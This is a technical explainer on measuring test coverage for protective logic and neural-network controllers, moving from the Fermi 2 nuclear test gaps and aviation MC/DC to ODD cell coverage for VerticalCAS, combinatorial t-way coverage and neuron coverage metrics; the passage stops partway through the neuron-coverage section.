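# Checking test coverage of safety monitors and learned controllers that have no written logic

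## What a coverage check does when the logic is written down

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests exercises. Engineers usually express it as a percentage, for example of the lines in a program or the contacts in a relay circuit. A rule called a coverage criterion lists what the tests must exercise, and the percentage is the share of that list they reach. Nuclear and aviation regulators care about coverage because protective systems seldom have to act, so a fault in one can go unnoticed for years until the system is needed.

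Counting is straightforward when the system's logic is written down on paper or in source code, but for safety monitors and learned controllers it often isn't. A safety monitor watches a system and raises an alarm, blocks an action or hands over control when it detects danger. A learned controller, usually a neural network, chooses actions based on training rather than written rules. Engineers can build a monitor from relays or ordinary code, but some monitors are themselves neural networks, and others come from suppliers who keep the design to themselves. An auditor then has test results but no drawing to compare them with. The value of a drawing is clearest in a case where drawings existed but nobody had compared them closely enough with the tests.

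### The drawing and the test procedure

On 10 January 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits*, better known as Generic Letter 96-01, to every company that operated a US power reactor. The letter concerned the circuits that shut a reactor down, start emergency cooling and switch to diesel generators when outside power fails. The companies already tested these circuits on a schedule. The NRC asked them to compare the test procedures with the electrical schematics and logic diagrams and confirm that the procedures covered every portion of the logic, "including the parallel logic, interlocks, bypasses and inhibit circuits".

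A test that looks complete can miss any item on that list. Parallel logic gives two or more routes to the same action, so a pump that starts by one route passes the test even if the other route does not work. An interlock holds an action back until some other condition is true, and an inhibit circuit blocks the action. When either works properly, nothing happens, so a tester has to deliberately check that the action stays blocked. A bypass switches a protection off on purpose, for example during start-up, and somebody has to check that it does not do so at other times.

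The NRC had first warned of the problem in October 1988, in *Inadequate Testing of Relay Contacts in Safety-Related Logic Systems* (1988), and had issued five more notices by March 1995. It estimated that the comparison would take an average of 2,000 hours per response. The NRC's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, agreed in *Proposed Final Generic Letter* (1995) that the staff had to deal with the problem, but preferred using existing inspection programmes to sending a letter. Two members dissented and backed the letter.

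The NRC's main example was Fermi 2, a reactor in Michigan. *Licensee Event Report (LER) No. 94-003-02* (1994), from the plant's operator, Detroit Edison, describes the event. On 15 July 1994, with no fuel in the reactor, an engineer was revising a test procedure to account for new test switches. The procedure covered the electrical part of a pump's start circuit, and the engineer checked whether it overlapped with the procedure for the instrumentation part. The two did not overlap, and neither tested the conductors that joined the two parts. The procedures also omitted a check that a breaker would stay open while its supply voltage was too low. Detroit Edison declared all four emergency diesel generators inoperable, although they otherwise worked.

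The company widened the search and kept finding gaps. The emergency cooling logic could start a diesel generator by several routes, and the procedures had not tested them separately. In October reviewers found that staff had checked the contacts that command certain pumps to trip and a certain valve to close, but had not checked that the pumps tripped or the valve closed. By November the list of gaps included parts of the logic that shuts down the reactor.

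Detroit Edison traced the trouble to 1988, when staff wrote the procedures without fully understanding how far neighbouring tests had to overlap. A 1991 review specifically of overlap missed the problem for the same reason. Among other remedies, the company promised drawings that would show where one test ended and the next began. Even after these reviews, in September 1995, it found more logic around the diesel generators' output breakers that had not been adequately tested. Lochbaum (2014) makes the general point in *Post-installation and Post-maintenance Testing* that tests from A to B, from B to C and from C to D do not always establish that A reaches D.

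The gaps at Fermi 2 were probably not very dangerous, since the logic worked when Detroit Edison ran the corrected tests. But before the review, Detroit Edison did not know that it had no test evidence for those conductors. The NRC conceded that incomplete tests had probably left out only very small portions of the circuits, and it knew of no case in which such a gap had made a safety system unavailable during an event. It still argued for acting, because a failed component in an untested portion could go undetected for a long time, and because failure of the reactor protection system was among the dominant contributors to core damage in risk assessments. These systems are rarely called on to act, so a record without failures is weak evidence that any one contact works.

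### Four tests out of eight

Aviation applies the same comparison to software and expresses the result as a number. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure under DO-178B, the document that US aviation software developers then used to obtain approval. Engineers first write tests from the requirements. They then measure which parts of the code those tests ran and investigate the parts they did not. For the most critical software, level A, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

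A small shutdown rule shows how it works. Suppose a protection system must trip the reactor if A and (B or C), where A means that the reactor is at power, B that the pressure is high and C that the temperature is high. The whole expression is a decision, and A, B and C are its conditions. Three conditions, each true (T) or false (F), make eight combinations. MC/DC requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome independently, and four combinations are enough for that:

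| Test | A | B | C | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | trip |
| FTF | false | true | false | no trip |
| TFF | true | false | false | no trip |
| TFT | true | false | true | trip |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A must have caused the change. Likewise, TTF and TFF isolate B, and TFT and TFF isolate C. A test can belong to more than one pair, so the minimum for a decision with n conditions is generally n + 1 tests, while running every combination would take 2ⁿ.

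Weaker criteria need fewer tests but miss more errors. The next table applies several criteria to the same rule and shows a wrong rule that would still pass under each one.

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Smallest set here | A wrong rule that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | run every statement | TTF | always trip |
| Decision coverage | produce both outcomes | TTF, FTF | trip if A |
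| Condition/decision coverage | produce both outcomes, and make each condition both true and false | TTT, FFF | trip if A and B and C |
| MC/DC | show each condition's independent effect | TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT | trip if A and exactly one of B and C |
| Multiple condition coverage | run every combination | all eight | none |

A system built with the wrong rule in the MC/DC row would trip on high pressure alone or high temperature alone, but not when both were high. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that only a test with both inputs true can tell an ordinary "or" from an exclusive one, and MC/DC does not require that test. Adding TTT would catch this particular error.

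MC/DC is a compromise because testing every combination of conditions can take too long. In software from five airborne systems in 1995, about four in five logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Running all combinations of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC can be achieved with 37 tests.

A gap like the one at Fermi 2 can also occur in code. Suppose a programmer splits the shutdown rule into two lines, the first computing M as "B or C" and the second computing the trip as "A and M". Three tests, TTF, FFT and TFF, now satisfy MC/DC for each line. But C is true only in FFT, where A is false and the system cannot trip whatever the value of C. If C were disconnected from the trip, the final output would still be correct in all three tests. Hayhurst and colleagues use an equivalent example to warn that covering each part of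 the logic separately does not guarantee coverage of the whole.

### What the written logic supplied

In both the relay circuit and the program, the auditor could draw up a finite list from the written logic, because a schematic has a fixed number of contacts and a program has a fixed number of decisions. The auditor could then match each entry to a test, and any entry without a test was a gap. The joining conductors at Fermi 2 turned out to be such a gap when somebody checked. The auditor could stop when every entry had a test, because testing under the given criterion was then complete.

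*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes an everyday use of a coverage check on conventional code for a drone. DO-178C is the successor to DO-178B. The first set of inputs gave lower statement and branch coverage than the developers expected in several files, so their next step was to write more specialised test cases for those files.

If the tests cover every requirement and the list still contains code that has not run, that code may do something no requirement calls for. The list cannot reveal a requirement that the programmers never implemented, because that requirement has no code. This is one reason the aviation procedure starts from requirements and measures code coverage afterwards.

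### Exercising a behaviour and checking that it is right

A test can run a piece of logic without showing whether the logic did the right thing. To show that, the test needs an oracle, which is whatever is used to judge whether its result is right. The oracle may be a written requirement, an engineer's calculation, a second program or a person who looks at the output. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the aviation guidance counts code as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to, whereas coverage tools mostly record only that a line ran.

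Fermi 2 had trouble with oracles as well as with coverage. Some of the procedures that Detroit Edison reviewed in 1994 had acceptance criteria loose enough to pass results outside the plant's licensed limits, though the latest measurements were within those limits. A longer-running problem was discovered at the plant in August 2006. According to *Futility at the Utility* (2007), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group and critic of the NRC, workers had tested the protection system for the emergency diesel generators for twenty years with "the wrong answer key", after a discrepancy arose in 1986. The system passed repeatedly, but the passes did not show whether it would have worked in an emergency. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because each would have used the same wrong answers.

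Coverage and the oracle can therefore fail separately. Tests miss a fault if none of them takes the route that contains it, and they can also miss it if they cover every route but the expected results are wrong.

### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

A neural network is also a program, so a coverage tool will produce a percentage for it, but the network's decisions are not in the program text.

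A single artificial neuron can implement the shutdown rule. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes the score 2A + B + C − 2.5 and trips if the score is above zero. TTF and TFT both score 0.5 and trip. TFF scores −0.5 and does not, and the other five combinations also give the right result. The code is one multiplication-and-addition followed by one comparison, so any input runs every line. The comparison counts as a single condition, so two tests, TTF and FTF, give full MC/DC. If the weight on C is changed from 1 to 0, high temperature no longer has any effect, yet the code is the same, the two tests still pass, and the coverage report still shows 100%. MC/DC required a test for C in the written rule because C was a separate condition there, but in the neuron C's effect is set by a number in a data file, which the coverage check does not examine.

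An engineer can test all eight combinations of three yes-or-no inputs, but not every possible camera image, and practical networks contain thousands or millions of parameters. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains why code coverage is uninformative for such networks. A basic network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every element. The code may contain many branches, but many of them depend on the fixed size of the matrices and hardly at all on the values in them. Different inputs therefore tend to run the same lines and take the same branches, even when they produce very different outputs.

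*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage for fifteen neural networks, three for each of five tasks that included image recognition, steering a car and detecting malicious software. For every network, ten randomly chosen test inputs were enough to reach 100% line coverage of the Python code, and for most networks a single input was enough. The share of neurons whose output exceeded a set threshold (0.75, after rescaling) for at least one of the ten inputs ranged from 0.3% to 33.1%. Tests can therefore execute every line of code and still leave out a great deal of a network's possible internal activity. This result does not establish that the neurons below the threshold hid faults, and whether neuron counts indicate anything about faults is contested.

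In one of their examples, a steering network correctly turned left for one image but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same scene. A line-coverage tool would have recorded no additional coverage from the second image.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, reach the same view in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025). They write that one test case can give 100% structural coverage of a network, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. By that standard, even the neurons that Pei and colleagues counted as inactive are covered, so the coverage figure depends heavily on how "exercised" is defined. Researchers have tried to adapt MC/DC to neurons, and aviation regulators are working out separate rules for machine learning.

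A trained network weakens the link from requirement to test as much as it weakens the coverage count. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) observes that a trained network has no such intermediate design, because the training process and the resulting weights take the place of source code, and the requirements document specifies neither. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that people cannot interpret the weights. An engineer therefore cannot pick out a weight and name the hazard it addresses. Coverage still formally defines a point at which testing can stop, but the tests reach it on the first input.

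### A learned controller with an answer key

If the code does not supply a list of cases to test, the system's operational design domain (ODD) might. The ODD is the stated range of conditions, such as altitudes, speeds, weather or traffic, in which the designers intend the system to work. It is written down even when the controller's logic is not, and in favourable cases an auditor can work through all of it.

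*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, using simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and advises a manoeuvre. In the horizontal version, the inputs include the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its relative heading, the time to closest approach and the previous advice. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An optimisation procedure computes the best advisory for each point on a grid of situations and stores the answers in a table. The raw results for the full system need hundreds of gigabytes, but a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers therefore train a neural network to reproduce the table in far less space.

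The network is a learned controller, but the table can still serve as an oracle because it has an answer for every grid point. Christensen and colleagues tested their networks at all of these points. The better networks matched the table on at least 97% of them, and the correct answers for the rest were stored in a small supplementary table that the system consults first. The combined system therefore gives the tabulated answer at every grid point. This check doesn't prove anything about the network's behavior between grid points, and it can't detect errors in the table itself.

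Even with the table, a sweep of single situations can miss failures because a collision-avoidance system works in a closed loop, in which a controller's actions change the situation it observes next. Advice to turn left changes the distance and bearing that the system receives a moment later, and the advice itself becomes one of the next inputs. The sweep checks each answer by itself and does not follow the encounter to its end, but a series of individually reasonable answers may still bring two aircraft too close together.

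Few learned controllers come with a list of correct outputs to test against. Nobody has tabulated the correct steering angle for every image a driving network might see, and labels are expensive even where people can supply them. Pei and colleagues note that even a security professional has trouble judging whether a file is malicious without running it. They instead gave the same input to several networks trained for the same task and treated any disagreement as a sign that at least one of them was wrong. This method needs no labels, but it requires building at least one more network for the task, and it can't detect a mistake that all the networks make in the same way.

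## Dividing the operating conditions into cells and counting those tested

Christensen and colleagues could test their collision-avoidance networks at every point of a grid because an optimisation procedure had already laid the grid out. Without such a grid, engineers can build one from the ODD. They divide the range of each parameter, such as altitude or speed, into intervals called bins, and each combination of one bin per parameter is a cell. A test covers a cell if its conditions fall inside that cell at least once. The coverage score is the share of cells the tests cover. An empty cell, like an untested contact in a relay circuit, is a gap that engineers can write a test to fill.

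### The procedure

EASA, the European aviation regulator, expects test data to cover the whole ODD but does not specify how to show this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure. The team works at the German Aerospace Center, and its steps are:

1. List the parameters of the ODD and their ranges.
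2. Group parameters that describe similar conditions. The type and intensity of rain or snow could become a single precipitation parameter, provided that the grouping does not hide a difference that matters for safety.
3. Find dependencies between parameters. Some follow from physics and have an exact formula, while engineers can only estimate others from data.
4. Remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot lead to harm.
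5. Divide what remains into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more.
6. Count the cells that the tests have entered, turn the empty ones into new tests, run those and count again.

Under a strict rule, a dependency estimated from data does not justify removing a cell. Two conditions that rarely occur together may still coincide, so leaving out the combination needs the regulator's agreement.

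### The VerticalCAS study

Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, the vertical counterpart of the horizontal system that Christensen and colleagues tested. It issues one of nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. Five variables describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
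|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine advisories | 9 | 1 |
| Cells in total | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The team did not need to group parameters because there were so few. It collapsed the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory into one bin each, which removed 99.7% of the cells, and then used physics to remove more.

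The altitude limit comes from how fast the two aircraft can close the gap between them. A near mid-air collision means, vertically, a separation of less than 100 feet. The intruder flies level in these simulations, so only the own aircraft can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With τ seconds left, it can therefore close at most 53.3τ feet. An encounter can only become a near collision if the altitude difference now is no greater than

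h_max(τ) = 100 + 53.3τ feet,

up to the edge of the ODD at 1,500 feet. With 10 seconds left the limit is 633 feet, so the team could leave out an intruder 900 feet above. From about 26 seconds upwards the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and removes nothing.

The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart, with the intruder above and the own aircraft descending, or the reverse. This removes half of the 32 vertical-rate bins at each altitude. Applying the altitude limit at the middle of each cell leaves 4,776 of the 6,000 altitude-time pairs, and 4,776 × 16 gives the published total of 76,416 cells.

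Stefani and colleagues used 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations as test data. The rows fell in 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. The physical constraints ruled out more than two-thirds of those 6,455 cells. Of the 76,416 cells that satisfied the constraints, 2,001 contained data, or 2.62%. Low coverage was to be expected, because the team had not designed the simulations for coverage and consecutive rows often recorded consecutive moments of the same encounter. The useful result was the list of 74,415 empty cells, which a script can translate back into altitudes, rates and times for new simulations.

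Checking each parameter separately would have hidden most of this gap. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) checked parameters separately with 1.97 million rows from the same series of simulations, using somewhat different ranges. The data filled 89.65% of the bins for relative altitude, 64.35% of those for own vertical rate and all of those for time. Such scores can coexist with 2.62% because tests can fill the bins for each parameter while missing most of the combinations. For example, ten tests along the diagonal of a ten-by-ten grid fill every row and column but only ten of the hundred cells.

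### What the removed cells and collapsed variables can hide

The altitude limit is a strong reason to remove a cell because it holds whatever the network advises, as long as the own aircraft stays within its maximum rate and the intruder stays level. Rounding weakens this reason slightly, because if the team applied the limit at the middle of each cell, it removed some edge cells that still have one dangerous corner.

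The rule about aircraft moving apart is weaker. An aircraft descending away from an intruder above it is safe as long as it keeps descending, but the network might order it to climb. Tests in the remaining cells would show how the network responds to the dangerous climb, but not the mistaken order that started it. Stefani and colleagues describe their reduction as conservative and say that it discards no combination relevant to safety, a claim that seems too strong for this rule.

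Collapsing the previous advisory is a larger concern. The team reasoned that this variable keeps successive advisories consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But Julian and Kochenderfer, who created VerticalCAS, trained nine separate networks for it, one for each previous advisory (*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2019). In a system built that way, a test can cover one of the 76,416 cells by running a single network, leaving the other eight networks untested in the same conditions. The variable also carries some information about motion. In the simulation model of *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), the aircraft is still following the previous advisory when the next one arrives, because pilots take time to respond.

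Whether a network is safe can depend on the previous advisory. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyzed eight VerticalCAS networks over their full range of inputs for a level intruder, excluding "clear of conflict". The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six were unsafe, each with thousands of separate input regions where its advice could lead to an avoidable near collision. In one case, the network ordered a descent after an advisory to climb, and a near collision followed six seconds later. These may not be the same trained networks that the German team simulated, but a coverage score that ignores the previous advisory could not distinguish a test of a safe network from a test of an unsafe one.

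The same analysis applies to the intruder's vertical rate. When the intruder was climbing or descending, even the two networks that had been safe gave advice that led to near collisions. Restoring this variable would also raise the altitude limit. If both aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the vertical gap can close at 106.7 feet per second, and the limit with 10 seconds left rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. The intruder 900 feet above, which the earlier limit excluded, would then need to be tested.

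Julian and Kochenderfer also assumed a level intruder to keep their networks simple, which is defensible if the ODD states it. But a real aircraft may also meet intruders that are climbing or descending. The simulations could have covered at most 58,095 of the original 55,296,000 cells, about 0.1%, even if all nine previous advisories had occurred in every cell the simulations entered. Restoring only the previous advisory would multiply the constrained list by nine, to 687,744 cells, which is probably manageable for a fast simulator.

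### How cell size changes the score

Stefani and colleagues set their altitude bins at 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and their time bins at one second. They chose these sizes by expert judgement and kept them uniform, although they note that finer time bins might be warranted where an advisory still leaves enough time to react.

The same data can produce very different scores with different cell sizes. Suppose an engineer doubles the width of every bin in the unconstrained grid, so that every eight old cells merge into one and 24,000 remain. The 6,455 covered cells then become at least 807 covered cells, if they were tightly packed, and at most 6,455, if no two of them merged. The score is therefore between 3.4% and 26.9%, with no new tests. If all the cells were merged into one, a single test would give 100%. Splitting all cells equally can lower the score or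 leave it unchanged, but can't raise it, because every covered small cell lies inside a covered large one.

A coverage percentage means little to an auditor without the ranges and bin widths. For example, Julian and Kochenderfer's original system handles altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet and vertical rates of up to 6,000 feet per minute, much wider ranges than those in the German study.

The drawback of narrower cells is that their number grows quickly, and Christensen and colleagues report that the full aviation systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified ones. But one test per cell is informative only if the controller behaves similarly throughout the cell, and the network's advice may change within the boundaries the engineer drew. To check for this, the engineer can test several points in a sample of cells and split those in which the advice differs. Even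 then, coverage shows only that a test was run in the cell, and someone still needs an oracle to judge whether the advice was right.

### Covering a few parameters at a time

VerticalCAS has five variables, while the ODD of a road vehicle may have dozens. Ten parameters with four values each make 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Engineers can instead use a shorter list that contains every combination of values for any t parameters, a criterion called t-way coverage. For t = 2, there are 45 pairs of parameters with 16 pairs of values each, so the list has 720 entries. Each test sets all ten parameters, so it covers 45 entries.

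| Parameters taken together | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Tests needed, at the very least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 | 4,096 |
| 10 (all) | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The last column is a lower limit, because in practice tests repeat some combinations. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives an example with 20 parameters of ten values each. Covering all pairs of values takes at least 100 tests, and one tool generated a set of 180 that covers them.

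Engineers can also measure t-way coverage on data they already have. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the number of valid t-way combinations in the data divided by the number possible. A related measure compares two data sets and gives the share of combinations in one that are missing from the other. For example, if the training images for a driving network include rain and darkness but never together, and the images from the road include rainy nights, the combination of rain and darkness counts as missing. This comparison doesn't require a complete list of possible combinations. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) is about using it to anticipate where a classifier will make errors.

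### How many parameters a failure needs

Testing only pairs or triples makes sense if failures seldom depend on more parameters than that. The evidence that they seldom do is fairly good for conventional software. Kuhn and colleagues examined several collections of real failures to see how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. Tests of all pairs would have caught 97% of the reported flaws in 109 medical device recalls that gave enough detail to tell, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. One or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures in a web browser and a web server, and none needed more than six. But tests of all pairs caught only about half of the bugs in the engine and interfaces of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe.

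Later summaries agree. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), studies of fault reports found that testing pairs catches over 70% of faults, testing triples about 90%, and testing six-way combinations nearly all. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule and suggests that testing all four-way to six-way combinations can provide very strong assurance. One of the six studies in NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* used a module of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace. Its results also fit the rule, but the module was conventional code and the researchers had planted the errors themselves.

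The rule may not carry over to learned controllers. It probably holds because programmers mostly write decisions with few conditions, as in the airborne software that Hayhurst and colleagues described. A neural network has no such decisions, and a single neuron can combine all of its inputs. Kuhn and colleagues themselves warned that the approach may work less well for real-time software that depends on sequences of events, and that continuous parameters first have to be divided into classes whose members behave alike. Both difficulties usually arise with learned controllers.

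VerticalCAS also shows that the physical problem may need more than pairs. Suppose that a level intruder is 1,000 feet above, the own aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and 20 seconds remain. The two will meet at the same altitude. Three other tests cover every pair of those values without putting the aircraft on a collision course:

| Intruder's relative altitude | Own vertical rate | Time left | Separation at closest approach |
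|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 3,000 ft/min | 5 s | 750 ft |
| 1,000 ft | 0 ft/min | 20 s | 1,000 ft |
| 0 ft | 3,000 ft/min | 20 s | 1,000 ft |

A test set could thus reach full pairwise coverage and still omit the encounter that matters most. Even counting the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory, the system has only five variables, so a rule that calls for up to six-way combinations requires as many tests as covering every combination.

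Some evidence from image and language classifiers is more encouraging. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) disturbed the inputs of five trained models in several ways at once, such as blurring, brightening and enlarging an image. Three disturbances at six levels of severity each give 216 combinations. The researchers measured accuracy on the 91 combinations with at most two disturbances, then trained a simple model on the results to predict accuracy on the 125 with all three. In experiments with three and four disturbances, the error in predicted accuracy, averaged over groups of combinations, was below 7%. Testing disturbances in pairs therefore provided most of the information about average accuracy in these tasks.

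Good average accuracy does not rule out rare failures, though. Where all three disturbances were severe, the largest error was about 11 percentage points, which a safety engineer looking for one dangerous combination could not ignore. These models also classified single inputs and did not control anything. For a learned controller, t-way coverage is a sensible minimum and a good way to find obvious gaps in the data. Calling a four-way test set "effectively exhaustive", as NIST does for ordinary software, would require evidence that the controller's failures follow the same rule.

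### Images and other inputs without natural parameters

Every method so far starts from a list of parameters. An image's only parameters are its pixels, and even a 64-by-64 black-and-white image has 4,096 pixels. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise, so dividing them into cells would be pointless.

Alternatively, a generative model can find the parameters. A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks, one that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and one that rebuilds the image from them. After training on simple drawings of shapes, the numbers may correspond roughly to position, size, rotation and shape. Byun and Rayadurgam proposed dividing the space of these numbers into cells and counting the ones that tests enter. However, they counted full combinations, and there can be around 10⁸¹ of these for common image collections.

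*Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) made the idea practical. The method first rejects any test image that does not resemble the training data, because the autoencoder would assign even a meaningless image to a cell. It then compresses each remaining image into a set of numbers and ignores those that hardly vary from one image to the next. It divides the range of each of the other numbers into intervals that should occur equally often, and measures t-way coverage over the intervals, leaving out combinations that are too improbable under the model.

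The worked example has four test images of simple shapes. One is entirely black, and the method rejects it. The autoencoder compresses each of the other three into ten numbers, of which only five vary meaningfully. Dividing each of those five into four intervals gives 20 intervals to cover, and the three images cover 11 of them, or 55%. The second half of the autoencoder, which turns numbers back into images, can also create images for the nine uncovered intervals, and two new images are enough to cover them all.

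Dola and colleagues evaluated the method on three image collections. The coverage score was more sensitive to differences between test sets than several neuron-based measures were. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain more inputs that revealed faults. This correlation is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a particular empty cell is likely to contain a fault.

The score also depends on the generative model. The model learns what is normal from the training data, so a hazard missing from those data does not appear as an empty cell, and a test image of it may be rejected at the first step. The black image in the example is harmless in a collection of shapes, but for a safety monitor on a vehicle it could represent a failed camera, which is worth testing. The engineer also chooses how much a number must vary to count as meaningful, and Dola and colleagues recommend repeating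 that analysis for every new collection. If the threshold includes a number that varies only a little, some of its intervals will be impossible to fill and the score can't reach 100%.

In the experiments, the choice of autoencoder made little difference to how well the method detected variety. But the method's cells may not mean anything to a person, because the autoencoder may combine several features in one number or spread one feature across several. An auditor who finds an empty cell for "cyclist at night" knows which hazard it relates to. If the empty cell is the third interval of the seventh number, the auditor has to turn it back into a picture first, and the picture may not explain much.

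### Scenes and situations on the road

A vehicle's network receives pixels, but engineers can often describe the image in ordinary terms. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements such as avoiding collisions concern objects, where they are and how they move. Scene coverage counts combinations of the road layout, the weather, the light and the other road users present at one moment. Situation coverage adds what those road users are doing in relation to the vehicle. For example, a scene might include a cyclist beside a car, and the situation would add that the cyclist is passing on the right as the car prepares to turn right.

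*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by De Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the ODD appears in a set of recorded driving scenarios, which is the same idea as counting cells. The second is how much of the recorded driving fits into the scenario categories that engineers have defined. *What Did I Learn?* proposes its own version of the first measure for a learned route planner, counting how many variants of a road context appear in the planner's training data.

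An invented example shows why both are useful. Suppose a team's catalogue has four kinds of junction, five kinds of road user, six manoeuvres and three levels of light, which makes 360 situations, and the team's recordings contain 270 of them. Coverage of the catalogue is 75%, and the team can simulate the 90 missing situations. Suppose also that two of the 50 recorded hours fit no category because a police officer was directing the traffic, so the catalogue describes 96% of the driving. Simulations based on this catalogue could not have produced the police officer, because it has no parameter for one. If the team adds that parameter with the values yes and no, the catalogue grows to 720 situations and the 75% falls by nearly half, even though the team has lost no tests and its catalogue has improved.

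## Measuring activity inside a neural network, and whether it predicts faults

A catalogue of driving situations includes only those an engineer has thought of, so it may omit a police officer directing traffic. Engineers don't have to think up the neurons in a network, and a program can record what each one does during a test. Since 2017 researchers have based many coverage criteria on such recordings, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on testing with them. Most of the criteria are simple, but it is unclear whether tests with higher scores find more faults, and several careful studies found little or no connection.

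### A network small enough to work by hand

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a number, its activation. In a very common design, it outputs zero when the sum is negative, so it is either on or off. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain their criteria using a network with two inputs, x and y, and two layers of three neurons each, not counting the output layer.

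| First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|
| a₁ = 4x + y | b₁ = 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃ |
| a₂ = −2y | b₂ = 3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃ |
| a₃ = −x + y | b₃ = −a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃ |

Six tests give the activations below. A number in brackets is a negative sum, which the neuron replaced with zero.

| Test | x | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 (−0.1) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 (−0.4) |
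| B | 0 | −1 | 0 (−1) | 2 | 0 (−1) | 0 (−14) | 12 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (−2) | 1 | 3 | 0 (−2) | 8 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 (−0.2) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 (−0.5) |
| E | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 (−0.2) | 0 (−0.8) | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 (−1) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

### Counting neurons and ranges of output

The count of active neurons that Pei and colleagues introduced with DeepXplore in 2017 is known as neuron coverage. For a threshold t, the formula is:

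neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t in at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

With t = 0, test A covers three of the six neurons (a₁, b₁ and b₂), or 50%, and tests B and C together cover all six, or 100%. With t = 1, B and C cover only four, or 67%. The count also ignores which neurons are on at the same time. B and C reach 100% at t = 0 even though neither test turns on a₁ and a₂ together, which test E does.

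Ma and colleagues proposed finer counts in DeepGauge (2018). The engineer first runs the training data through the network and records the lowest and highest output of every neuron. For k-multisection coverage, the engineer divides the range between them into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests enter. Boundary coverage counts the regions above and below the range instead. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, give formulas that amount to the following:

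k-multisection coverage = (sections entered, over all neurons) ÷ (k × number of neurons)

boundary coverage = (upper regions entered + lower regions entered) ÷ (2 × number of neurons)

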